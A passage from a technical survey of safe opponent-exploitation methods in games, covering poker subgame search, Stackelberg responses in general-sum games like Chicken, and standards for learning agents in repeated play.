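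Both parts are close to the best possible. For some defaults, any algorithm with a constant loss has regret of at least order √(T/δ) when T is large. A 2015 result by Lattimore, which Müller and colleagues cite, rules out the combination if the default is a single move. If the default mixes several moves but leaves out others, the agent can ignore the omitted moves. It keeps its protection, but it can exploit the opponent's mistakes only with the remaining moves.

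An agent can take a long time to benefit from the guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, the settings in the proof give R ≈ 141, so the agent starts with less than 1 per cent of its weight on the learner. The first phase can end only once a fixed strategy is ahead by about 560 units in the original payoffs. Against an opponent who plays half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, paper would be only about 250 units ahead by the end of the match.

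Müller and colleagues saw quicker results in Kuhn poker. They ran their algorithm, an equilibrium strategy and an ordinary no-regret learner for 1,000 rounds, and repeated each experiment five times. The equilibrium strategy and the new algorithm both won money from the ordinary learner and lost none. The three methods then played opponents with fixed weaknesses:

- One opponent played the equilibrium strategy but always bet with a jack. The equilibrium strategy won nothing from this mistake. The new algorithm did about the same at first, then began to win nearly as fast as possible.
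- Another raised or called exactly when it held a queen or king. The equilibrium strategy won some money, but the new algorithm eventually won faster.
- A third played at random in a fifth of rounds and otherwise followed the equilibrium. Here the new algorithm did only slightly better than the equilibrium strategy.

The ordinary learner eventually won at the same rate as the new algorithm against all three opponents, but it lost money first. None of these opponents reacted to the agent. Regret is also hard to interpret when an opponent does react, because it compares the agent with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and the opponent might have played differently against that strategy.

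### A floor per round, on the total or in the limit

These methods limit different losses. The table gives the largest total expected loss that each guarantee allows in plain rock-paper-scissors. Müller and colleagues' limit of 1 becomes 2 in this game because its payoffs run from −1 to 1.

| Method | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε of 0.05 in every round | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
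| Safe Policy Selection with f(t) = 1/t | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Risk what you've won in expectation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B)-Prod with η = 0.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Müller and colleagues' algorithm | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a fixed ε, as in Guo's method, the guaranteed minimum payoff applies to every round. Wang and colleagues guarantee a higher minimum per round, equal to the game value, but only with high probability.

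A floor on the total permits much larger losses in individual rounds. Suppose an opponent plays 500 rocks and then 500 scissors against an agent that uses (A, B)-Prod with η = 0.04, with paper as the model's strategy in every round. The agent wins about 418 units in the first half and loses about 402 in the second. It loses almost a whole unit per round for several hundred rounds, but the guarantee still holds because the earlier winnings cover the loss. This may be acceptable to a poker player with a large bankroll, but not to an agent that cannot tolerate one very bad round.

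Safe Policy Selection's guarantee in the limit covers only the average loss per round. A total loss that grew with √T would also satisfy it, since losing 1,000 units over a million rounds averages 0.001 per round. In a short match, the choice of f therefore matters more than the limit.

A designer can set a floor for each round and for the total. The agent keeps the running budget k but never plays a strategy whose exploitability exceeds a fixed ε, even when k is larger. It then loses at most ε on average in any round, and its total expected loss stays at zero. The agent gains less from an opponent who has already made large mistakes, because it can no longer risk the whole budget in one round. Both floors depend on an accurate game value. If the default is only an approximate equilibrium, its error can recur in every round, so Jeary and Turrini measure gifts relative to the default's own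 worst-case payoff instead of the game value.

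## How is this done in games too large to solve?

An agent that uses a restricted Nash response or an ε-safe best response has to solve the whole game again whenever its opponent model changes. In a large game, it does not have time to do this between hands. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, measured how long this takes in Flop Hold'em Poker, a version of hold'em with only the first two betting rounds. They gave the restricted Nash response about 190 seconds of processor time per update, because it could not converge in 10 seconds. Updating after every hand of a 1,000-hand match would take about 53 hours of processor time.

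Sampling reduces the computation needed for each pass through the game. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) describes a program that follows one path at a time through the altered game and updates only the information sets on that path. It learned faster than the standard method in smaller games, and its responses in limit hold'em won more from the modelled opponents than equilibrium play did. But the program still does this work before the match and has to start again for each new opponent model.

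### Searching from the current position

Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at no-limit hold'em, searched only the part of the game that could still happen. Such an agent starts with a blueprint and recomputes its play for the current subgame. A subgame is a set of situations and everything that can follow from them. If it contains one situation, it also contains any other that either player could confuse with it. In hold'em, the play after a particular flop and sequence of bets is a subgame, which includes every hand the players might hold.

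The right play in a subgame depends on how the opponent got there. Unsafe subgame solving assumes that the opponent got there by following the blueprint, which is the default strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent moves first and hides the move, so the subgame is the agent's reply. If the search assumes that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, as in the blueprint, every reply earns zero on average. The search may then return paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1.

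Safe subgame solving adds extra moves, called a gadget, at the top of the subgame to keep the new strategy from being more exploitable than the blueprint. Milec and colleagues describe two standard versions. With a resolving gadget, the opponent sees its hand and either plays on or leaves with the value that hand had against the blueprint. With a max-margin gadget, the opponent chooses which hand to hold. In the example, the hidden move replaces the hand, and both gadgets force the agent back to the default because any other reply loses to at least one hidden move.

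### Safe Exploitation Search

Liu and colleagues added an opponent model to this kind of search. For each hand the opponent could hold, let the improvement be the opponent's expected payoff under the blueprint minus the most the opponent can earn against the new strategy. Safe Exploitation Search maximises

p × [average improvement over the model's distribution of hands] + (1 − p) × [smallest improvement for any hand].

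In the rock-paper-scissors example, this is the same as the restricted Nash objective, with the same jumps at p = 2/3 and p = 8/9. In poker the two differ, because the opponent has more decisions to make inside the subgame. Safe Exploitation Search uses the model only to estimate which hands the opponent has on entering the subgame, and assumes the opponent plays perfectly from there. A restricted Nash response also relies on the model for the opponent's decisions inside the subgame.

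The program builds an altered subgame with two copies of the original, and a chance move that the agent cannot see selects which copy is played. With probability p, play goes to the copy where the opponent's hand is drawn from the model's distribution. Otherwise, it goes to the copy where the opponent picks the hand. The opponent plays freely in both copies. The program subtracts each hand's blueprint value from the opponent's payoffs, so the opponent picks the hand for which the agent's new strategy improves least on the blueprint. An ordinary equilibrium solver can then find the agent's strategy.

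Theorem 4.1 limits the exploitability of the result:

exploitability ≤ E* + 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)p).

E* is the lowest exploitability the agent can reach by changing the blueprint only inside the subgames. Δ is the largest difference, over the opponent's hands, between the blueprint value and the value against that least exploitable strategy. τ is the largest relative difference between the model's distribution of hands and the equilibrium distribution.

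At p = 0.3, the multiplier on Δ is 2.9 if the two distributions match, 5 if τ is 0.5 and 20 if τ is 1. The theorem gives no limit once the denominator reaches zero, which happens at p = 1/3 when τ is 1, as Milec and colleagues point out. A model has a τ of at least 1 if it rules out even one hand that an equilibrium player would sometimes hold. The bound is therefore weakest against opponents who play very differently from equilibrium, and these are often the most worth exploiting.

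Liu and colleagues tested the method against near-equilibrium opponents, which they made by randomly changing some action probabilities in a blueprint. They compared it with a restricted Nash response computed only within the subgame. The table shows results for a small modelling error. The original gives neither the game nor the unit, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

| p | Exploitability, restricted response in the subgame | Exploitability, Safe Exploitation Search | Payoff, restricted response in the subgame | Payoff, Safe Exploitation Search |
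|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 134.4 | 42.0 | −27.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 981.5 | 55.1 | −88.9 | 3.3 |

The restricted response lost heavily at high p because it relied on the model at every later decision, where even small errors matter against a near-equilibrium opponent. Safe Exploitation Search relied on the model for much less, but its payoff was still lower at p = 1 than at p = 0.

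In Flop Hold'em Poker, Safe Exploitation Search used 10 seconds of processor time per round. It won about as much as the whole-game restricted response that had 190 seconds, and was much less exploitable.

### Never more exploitable than the blueprint

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, raised three objections to this method. Its safety guarantee is only approximate and needs strict assumptions, a good p is hard to find, and the losses could become severe if the agent searches again at each new decision in a hand.

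In a large game, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so an agent already accepts some exploitability when it plays its default strategy, the blueprint. A proposed standard called adaptation safety therefore requires an exploiting strategy to be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

Ge and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors blueprint that plays (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which has an exploitability of 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses an average of 1/4 a round. The strategy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is no more exploitable and wins 1/4. An ε-safe best response, also limited to an exploitability of 1/4, plays (7/12, 1/12, 1/3) and wins 1/2.

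The search method OX-Search measures improvement relative to the most the opponent could earn against the blueprint. It maximises the average improvement over the model's distribution of hands, while requiring that the improvement is not negative for any hand.

This condition is stricter than adaptation safety. In rock-paper-scissors, if the search starts after the opponent's hidden move, the opponent's expected payoffs from the three moves add up to zero whatever the agent plays. The agent cannot lower one without raising another, so OX-Search has to return the blueprint and cannot find either of the better strategies. In poker, however, a new search can often improve on a rough blueprint for every hand at once. OX-Search can then give up some of that improvement on hands the opponent is unlikely to hold and gain more on the likely ones.

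Under the strict condition, the safety proof is short and does not use the opponent model. For every hand, the opponent can earn no more in the subgame than against the blueprint. At the opponent's earlier decisions, none of its options has become more valuable, so its best option hasn't either. At the agent's earlier decisions and at chance moves, the probabilities are unchanged, so the opponent's average payoff cannot rise. The same reasoning applies at each step back to the start of the game, so the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint (Theorem 4.3).

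By Theorem 4.4, if the opponent plays perfectly in the subgame, the agent earns at least (1 − ε)δ more than it would with the blueprint. Here δ is the largest improvement that some strategy can achieve for every hand at once, and ε is the largest fraction by which the model overstates the probability of a hand, relative to the model's own estimate. If the model makes one hand twice as likely as it really is, ε is at least 0.5. If the model includes a hand that the opponent never holds, ε is 1 and the agent is guaranteed only to do no worse than with the blueprint.

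The altered subgame again has two copies. In one, chance deals the opponent's hand from the model's distribution. In the other, chance deals each hand with equal probability, and the opponent can either play on or leave with a payoff of zero. The program reduces the opponent's payoffs with each hand by that hand's value against the blueprint, so playing on is profitable only if the agent has broken the condition for that hand.

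The second copy has probability kβ/(kβ + 1), where k is the number of opponent information sets at the top of the subgame and β sets the penalty for breaking the condition. If β is too small, the agent may break the condition despite the penalty. The extra exploitability is then at most the range of payoffs in the game divided by β (Theorem 4.6).

In Flop Hold'em Poker, there are 400 of these information sets and Ge and colleagues set kβ to 50, so β is 1/8. The limit is then eight times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. The program can instead check whether the opponent always plays on with some hand. If so, β may be too small. In the experiments, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint in both Leduc and Flop Hold'em Poker, even with large modelling errors. In Liar's Dice, some of its strategies broke the condition, and Ge and colleagues suggest that a larger β might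 help.

OX-Search was compared with Safe Exploitation Search and the restricted response in the subgame, both at p = 0.3. In Flop Hold'em Poker, OX-Search won more than either. In Leduc, it did about as well as Safe Exploitation Search, while the restricted response won more when the model was nearly right but much less as the model's errors grew. Against weaker Leduc opponents, OX-Search won more than the blueprint but less than the other two methods.

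### Using the model inside the subgame

Both methods use the model only to estimate the opponent's distribution of hands, which gives the agent no information in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent has no hidden hand at the start of a round. Milec and colleagues note that Safe Exploitation Search cannot exploit opponents in games where simultaneous moves are the only hidden information. Ge and colleagues list predicting later actions as future work for OX-Search.

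Milec and colleagues' own method, continual depth-limited restricted Nash response, uses these predictions. The agent looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses a value function, often a neural network, to estimate what each position at the limit is worth if both sides play perfectly from there. Within the look-ahead, the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely, as in the whole-game version. The agent uses the same value function against every opponent because training a separate one for each would take too long.

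The agent can therefore miss opponent mistakes beyond the search limit. For example, suppose the opponent in a version of matching pennies plays heads two thirds of the time. The agent earns 1 for matching heads. If both players choose tails, the opponent decides whether to pay 1 or 10, and this opponent always pays 10. The best response is tails, which earns 1/3 × 10 = 10/3. But if the search stops before the opponent decides what to pay, the value function is based on a payment of 1. Tails then appears to earn 1/3 and heads 2/3, so even at p = 1 the agent plays heads and earns 2/3. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each side half the time, would have earned 2.

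Protecting the agent from a free opponent is also harder here than in ordinary safe search. Standard gadgets can show whether a strategy has become more exploitable than the blueprint, but an agent that accepts some exploitability in return for gain also needs to know by how much, and the gadgets can get this wrong. In a small game that Milec and colleagues constructed, the agent's deviation loses 3 units against a free opponent. The estimated loss is 3.5 with the resolving gadget and 2 with the max-margin gadget. Overestimating the loss makes the agent pass up worthwhile gains, and underestimating it makes the agent more exploitable than intended.

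How much the agent can actually lose depends on what the opponent could have done earlier in the hand to steer play towards the agent's weakness. Milec and colleagues therefore keep every part of the game that the agent has already searched, from the first decision to the current one, and use the value function wherever play could leave that path. They call this the full gadget. Each search includes all the earlier ones, so if every step adds the same amount of game, four steps take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work instead of 4, and 100 steps take 5,050 instead of 100. The method suits poker, which has few steps, but not long games such as Stratego. Whether a gadget of fixed size could replace it is an open problem.

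If the value function and solutions are exact, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most p/(1 − p) times its gain against the model, the same limit as for the whole-game restricted Nash response. Errors weaken this limit, especially at high p, because the objective gives exploitability a weight of only 1 − p. An error of e in the objective can allow up to e/(1 − p) of extra exploitability, which is ten times the error at p = 0.9.

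In Leduc, Milec and colleagues tested the method on weak opponents, which they made by stopping CFR after a few iterations. At p = 0.5, the limit allows exploitability to be as large as the gain, but the measured exploitability rarely reached a tenth of it. In the 2024 version, they report that the agent could gain more than twice as much as the most profitable equilibrium strategy while staying almost unexploitable. Safe Exploitation Search gained only slightly more than that equilibrium strategy. When the value function was less accurate and the opponent played close to equilibrium, the new method's exploitability could exceed its gain.

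These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who found it harmful to trust the model inside the subgame. Liu and colleagues used strong opponents and deliberately inaccurate models, while Milec and colleagues used weak opponents and exact models. A model's predictions of later actions are more useful when the opponent makes large mistakes and the agent has observed them accurately.

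A linear mixture of an equilibrium strategy and a depth-limited best response takes less computation. The agent runs two searches at every decision and mixes their results, which takes at most twice as long as an ordinary search, however long the game is. But the mixture gains less for the same exploitability. In a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors, the full gadget gave the best trade-off, followed by the standard gadgets and then the mixture, while Safe Exploitation Search gained nothing.

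The largest test used only the depth-limited best response, the p = 1 case with no protection. It played SlumBot, a public program for heads-up no-limit hold'em, and won 1.774 big blinds per hand, more than twice what SlumBot would have lost by folding every hand. The previous methods had won 1.388 and 1.259. The model was exact because SlumBot's author had supplied its strategy. The result shows how much a fast search can win with a perfect model in a very large game, but it does not test the robust version.

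### Learning the balance by training

An agent can also learn from examples when to exploit an opponent and when to stay close to equilibrium. *StratFormer*, from April 2026, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to do this in Leduc hold'em. The trained network plays without search. It takes a record of the betting so far and running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations, and outputs the agent's action probabilities.

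In the first phase of training, the agent played an equilibrium strategy while the network learned to predict the opponent's actions. In the second phase, the network learned from two targets, the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current training opponent. The weight on the best response was 0.65 for an equilibrium opponent and rose to 1 for any opponent exploitable for at least 0.40 big blinds a hand. The weight therefore depended on how much the agent could win from the opponent, not on how much it could lose.

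The researchers tested the network on twelve new opponents, a mild and a strong version of each of six playing styles. The gains below are in big blinds per hand, relative to an equilibrium strategy playing the same deals.

| Opponent's style | Exploitability, mild | Gain, mild | Exploitability, strong | Gain, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls too much | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| Folds too much | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | 0.084 |
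| Raises wildly | 0.46 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.821 |
| Passive | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | 0.139 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | 0.193 |
| Tight and passive | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.53 | 0.046 |

The network gained against 8 of the 12 opponents, and its average gain over all 12 was 0.106. Almost two thirds of the total came from the strong version of the wild raiser, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. The evidence for several of the smaller gains is weak. The researchers ran three trials per opponent and calculated their 95 per cent intervals with a multiplier of 1.96, but the correct multiplier for three trials is about 4.3. With the correct multiplier, five of the gains and one of the losses are clearly different from zero.

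The clear loss was to the mild opponent who calls too much. *StratFormer* suggests that the network bluffed too often against a player who rarely folds. The network had counts of how often this opponent called but apparently chose the wrong response to them.

Against an equilibrium player, the network earned 0.050 less per hand than the equilibrium strategy. *StratFormer* presents this as evidence of near-equilibrium safety, but a small loss to an equilibrium player doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. For example, always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing on average to an equilibrium player, but its exploitability is 1. In poker too, when an equilibrium strategy mixes several actions at a decision, the agent can choose among them in any proportion without losing anything on average to an equilibrium opponent, but a best-responding opponent could exploit the changed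 proportions.

The loss of 0.050 is therefore only a lower limit on the network's exploitability, and the other results suggest a higher limit. The network's payoff against the mild over-caller was −0.165 a hand, compared with −0.037 when the equilibrium strategy played itself. Sampling error aside, the network's exploitability in that match must have been at least the difference, 0.128 a hand, even though the over-caller was not designed to exploit it.

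*StratFormer* does not report how much a best response would win against the network. Leduc is small enough that this can be calculated exactly for any one record of past play, but the network's strategy changes as the record grows. So a complete check would have to cover every record an opponent could create, including those designed to make the network play most exploitably.

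## What changes when the other side is not a pure adversary?

Most of the methods so far were designed for two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the agent's, and the worst-case default is an equilibrium strategy. When the two sides share some interests, as in traffic or negotiation, neither is guaranteed.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken as an example. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the opponent's.

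| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The agent's maxmin strategy is to swerve every time, which guarantees −1. This is the agent's security value, and it replaces the game value. The game also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time. The table below gives the agent's average payoffs.

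| Agent's strategy | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight | Opponent maximises its own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve 90 per cent of the time | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 or −1.9 |
| Always go straight | 1 | −10 | 1 |

Maxmin rules out going straight because the agent could lose 10. But if the agent is certain to go straight, the opponent loses 10 by doing the same and only 1 by swerving, so the opponent would have to give up 9 units to do the harm that maxmin guards against.

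The equilibrium strategy guarantees neither the equilibrium payoff nor the security value. If both drivers use it, each earns −0.1 on average. But if the opponent goes straight every time instead, the opponent still averages −0.1, while the agent's average falls to −1.9.

The default also encourages the opponent to exploit the agent. An opponent that knows the agent always swerves will go straight, and the agent will earn −1 every round. If they took turns swerving, each would average 0.

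An agent can instead plan for an opponent who sees the agent's strategy and then chooses the best response for itself. A strategy that gives the agent the highest payoff under this assumption is called a Stackelberg strategy. In Chicken, it is to go straight every time, which gives the agent a payoff of 1 if the opponent swerves as expected and −10 if the opponent goes straight anyway.

### A response with two safeguards

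Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, found that the earlier rules only partly carry over to general-sum games. An ε-safe best response still earns at least the security value minus ε. But if the opponent has a punishing move that makes the agent lose 5 whatever the agent does, every strategy has the same worst case, so the agent can play a full best response to the model even when ε is zero. A restricted Nash response has another problem in these games, because raising p can reduce the agent's payoff against the model.

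Their own method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, assumes that the opponent follows the model m with probability p and otherwise plays b(σ), its best response to the agent's strategy σ. The agent maximises

p × u(σ, m) + (1 − p) × u(σ, b(σ)),

subject to

u(σ, τ) ≥ security value − ε for every opponent move τ.

To compute the strategy, the agent solves one linear program for each opponent move. Each program finds the best strategy among those that make that move the opponent's best response and stay within the budget. The agent then picks the best of these strategies. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of moves.

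Suppose the model predicts that the opponent in Chicken will swerve half the time. With no limit on ε, the agent's strategy depends on p as follows:

| p | Agent goes straight | Payoff against the model | Payoff against a self-interested opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Always | −4.5 | 1 | −10 |
| 0.2 to 0.73 | 10 per cent of the time | −0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Above 0.73 | Never | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

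The agent goes straight just often enough, 10 per cent of the time, to make swerving as good for the opponent as going straight. The calculation assumes that the opponent breaks this tie in the agent's favour.

The table shows why the method needs two parameters. Lowering p moves the agent towards its default in a zero-sum game, but towards the Stackelberg strategy in this one, so an agent with little trust in its model would go straight every time and risk losing 10. The safety budget, ε, limits the loss against opponents who neither follow the model nor act in their own interest. If the agent goes straight with probability x, its worst payoff is −1 − 9x, so x can be at most ε/9. A budget of 0.9 lets the agent go straight 10 per cent of the time. With any smaller budget, it cannot give the opponent enough reason to swerve, so it always swerves itself.

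Damer and Gini's main example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but some pairs of moves also add 0.5 to both players' scores, and others subtract 0.5 from both. The opponent model predicts rock.

| Agent's strategy | Against rock | Against a self-interested opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Spock" 60 per cent, scissors 40 per cent | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
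| Always "Spock" | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With a budget of 1.5, the agent plays the 60–40 mixture until p reaches 0.6, then switches to Spock every time. The switch gains 0.8 against the model and loses 1.2 against a self-interested opponent. Damer and Gini proved that the ratio of gain to loss at every such jump is (1 − p)/p, which here is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The 0.7 against a self-interested opponent again depends on the opponent choosing rock when it earns the same from rock and paper. If it chose paper, the agent would earn −0.1, but the agent could make rock the better choice for the opponent by playing Spock slightly less often.

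### Setting the two parameters

The agent updates ε by the rule from Safe Policy Selection, with the security value in place of the game value.

The agent sets p by comparing two explanations of the opponent's past moves. Either the opponent followed the model, or it responded to the agent's strategy. Each explanation starts with a probability of 0.5, and p is the probability of the first. After each round, the agent multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of the observed move under that explanation, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. If the move had a probability of 0.2 under the model and 0.6 under the other explanation, p falls from 0.5 to 0.25. After three such rounds, it is about 0.04.

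The second explanation does not require the opponent to play its exact best response every time. If it did, an opponent could escape detection by always playing its second-best move. Damer and Gini instead give each move b a probability proportional to

exp(λ × opponent's expected payoff from b),

and choose the λ that best fits the opponent's record. At λ = 0 the opponent plays at random, and higher values mean that it favours profitable moves more strongly.

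In *Cooperation in Games* (2019), Damer describes p as the probability that the prediction is correct. More exactly, p is the probability of one explanation relative to one rival, so it can be high even when both explanations fit badly, if the rival fits worse.

### Results against three kinds of opponent

Damer and Gini ran matches of 100 rounds and repeated each 100 times. They deliberately used a poor method of prediction, fictitious play, to see how well each rule coped with errors. In the five-move game, the agents met three opponents:

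- One knew the agent's mixed strategy and maximised its own payoff. Both versions of the Stackelberg response, with and without the safety budget, recognised this within 10 to 20 rounds and did well. Safe Policy Selection treated the opponent as an enemy and earned only the security value.
- Another knew the strategy and minimised the agent's payoff. The methods with a safety budget soon returned to maxmin. Without the budget, the Stackelberg response did worse than the restricted Nash response, because it wrongly assumed that the opponent was self-interested.
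- The third watched for 50 rounds and then played a best response to what it had seen. By then, successful play had raised both ε and p, so the agents that relied on them were slow to adjust. GIGA-WoLF, a learning method that makes no predictions, reacted faster.

The Stackelberg response can gain far more in a game with more to share. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 extra and the other loses 1. With a bonus of only 1, both players naming the same number is always an equilibrium, because undercutting gains nothing, though Damer and Gini give only both naming 1 as the equilibrium. If the agent commits to 10, a self-interested opponent earns 10 by naming either 9 or 10, and the agent gets 8 or 10. The agent's worst case is 0, only 1 below the security value.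 Against a self-interested opponent, the Stackelberg methods did well, while the other methods led both players to name 1 or close to it.

Damer and Gini did not prove any guarantee for how the agent learns p. They also point out that a mildly hostile opponent can hold the agent to its security value, even though the agent might have done better by offering that opponent more to cooperate.

### Several opponents

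Damer and Gini's method is for two players, while Ganzfried's safe equilibrium works with any number. In the two-player version, if we treat only the opponent as potentially hostile, then with probability h the opponent plays whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise it plays a best response to the agent. The agent plays a best response to this mixture. Unlike a Stackelberg leader, the agent does not assume that the opponent will adjust to a strategy it commits to.

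In Chicken, swerving 90 per cent of the time remains a safe equilibrium strategy while h, the probability that the opponent is hostile, is at most 0.1. The agent is willing to mix its moves only if the opponent goes straight exactly 10 per cent of the time overall. A hostile opponent always goes straight, and when h is at most 0.1, a rational opponent can go straight just often enough to bring the total to 10 per cent. When h is above 0.1, the total is always higher than that, so the agent always swerves. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender chooses which of three targets to guard. When h is between 0.314 and 0.569, the defender's safe equilibrium strategy is neither its Nash equilibrium strategy nor its maxmin strategy.

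A game can have several safe equilibria. In Chicken with h = 0.05, always swerving, swerving 90 per cent of the time and always going straight are each part of a safe equilibrium. The agent still has to guess which equilibrium the opponent expects.

With more players, each opponent has its own h. Ganzfried extends the restricted Nash response by replacing hostile play with a learned model. Opponent i follows its model with probability pᵢ and otherwise plays a best response to everyone else's strategies, while the agent plays a best response to them all. The agent can therefore set pᵢ high for an opponent it knows well and low for a stranger. But this version has no safety budget and assumes that anyone who departs from their model is rational, so a hostile stranger could still do serious damage.

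Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which no known algorithm can do quickly. The exact algorithm took an average of 3.8 seconds for two players with 25 moves each. For three players, it took 4.9 seconds with four moves each and 469 seconds with five. A faster method based on fictitious play approximates the equilibrium. The experiments measured running times and approximation errors on random games, not how much an agent earns against real opponents.

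### Learning during repeated play

When the same players meet repeatedly, the agent's moves can change how the other side plays later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Yet always defecting has no regret, because the regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed.

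In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham proposed three standards for a learning agent. The agent must meet each one with high probability, to within a small error, and the number of rounds this takes may grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in a chosen target class, the agent earns as much on average as a best response to that opponent.
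- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, the agent earns at least its lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- **Safety:** against everyone else, the agent earns at least its security value.

*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) specifies that the best response in the first standard is a whole algorithm, not a single move, so the target against Tit-for-Tat is 3. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts a later version with a stricter second standard. When copies play each other, they must reach a result that no other result improves on, and neither copy may earn less than its security value.

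Powers and Shoham's algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets their standards for opponents that never change strategy. It starts with a Stackelberg strategy and may try a best response if that strategy earns less than expected. It then compares the opponent's early move frequencies with its recent ones. If they are close, the agent treats the opponent as fixed and plays a best response to the whole record. If they differ but the Stackelberg strategy is earning as much as expected, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, it plays a best response to recent moves. From then on, it plays maxmin for a while whenever its recent average payoff falls below the security value. This fallback depends on the agent's payoff, so it works even if the agent has misjudged the opponent.

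Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, extend the target class to opponents whose next move depends on the last k rounds. No agent can do its best against all of them. One opponent might always cooperate, and another might cooperate until the agent defects once and then defect forever. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the second. Powers and Shoham therefore either exclude such opponents or compare the agent only with what it can still achieve after exploring. The exploration can be long, because if each player has two moves and k is 5, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible recent histories.

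### When the safe choice rewards a bully

MetaStrategy earned more than the competing algorithms against every type of opponent in Powers and Shoham's tests except copies of itself. But it always gave way to an opponent that committed to a demanding strategy, so it accepted the worse outcome in games like Chicken. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) argue that an agent known to give way encourages others to use demanding strategies.

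In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of Chicken, each player earns 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player earns 1 and the other earns 0.25. The agent's security value is 0.25, which it can guarantee by yielding. If the opponent always dares, yielding is both the agent's best response and its maxmin strategy, and the opponent earns 1. If the players took turns daring, each would average 0.625, which the paper treats as the fair value.

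The non-exploitability requirement applies when an opponent's fixed strategy keeps the agent clearly below a chosen standard of fairness and earns the opponent more than its fair value against maxmin. The agent must stop such an opponent from averaging more than its fair value in the long run, so that the opponent does not benefit from bullying.

Their algorithm, LAFF, tries several strategies in order of how much they could earn, and moves on when the current one falls short of its target. It checks for exploitation in two ways:

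1. While learning a best response, it checks whether its own average payoff is below the fairness standard, after an allowance for the cost of learning.
2. While playing maxmin, it checks whether the opponent's average payoff is too high.

In either case, the agent switches to its part of the fair solution and, if necessary, punishes the opponent for departing from it. In Chicken, a shared coin decides who may dare in each round. Against a bully who always dares, the agent averages 0.125, half of what it would get by yielding, but the bully averages 0.5, less than it would have earned by taking turns. The threat of punishment works only if the opponent, or whoever designed it, takes the threat into account.

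This protection conflicts with Powers and Shoham's third standard, because an agent cannot punish a bully and still guarantee its own security value. DiGiovanni and Tewari's guarantee of low regret therefore excludes opponents who earn too much when the agent plays maxmin. Their guarantee against exploitation holds only when there is a fair solution the agent can enforce.

### Advice about an opponent who is learning

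An opponent may be a no-regret learner, whose average regret goes to zero. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. The agent receives either a simulator of the learner or a prediction of the learner's payoffs as advice, and aims to earn about as much as its Stackelberg strategy would.

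To find that strategy, the agent has to discover how the learner responds to different strategies. It can play one strategy until the learner settles on a best response, then try another. Against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of moves available to the agent. These learners respond to the average of everything they have seen, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones.

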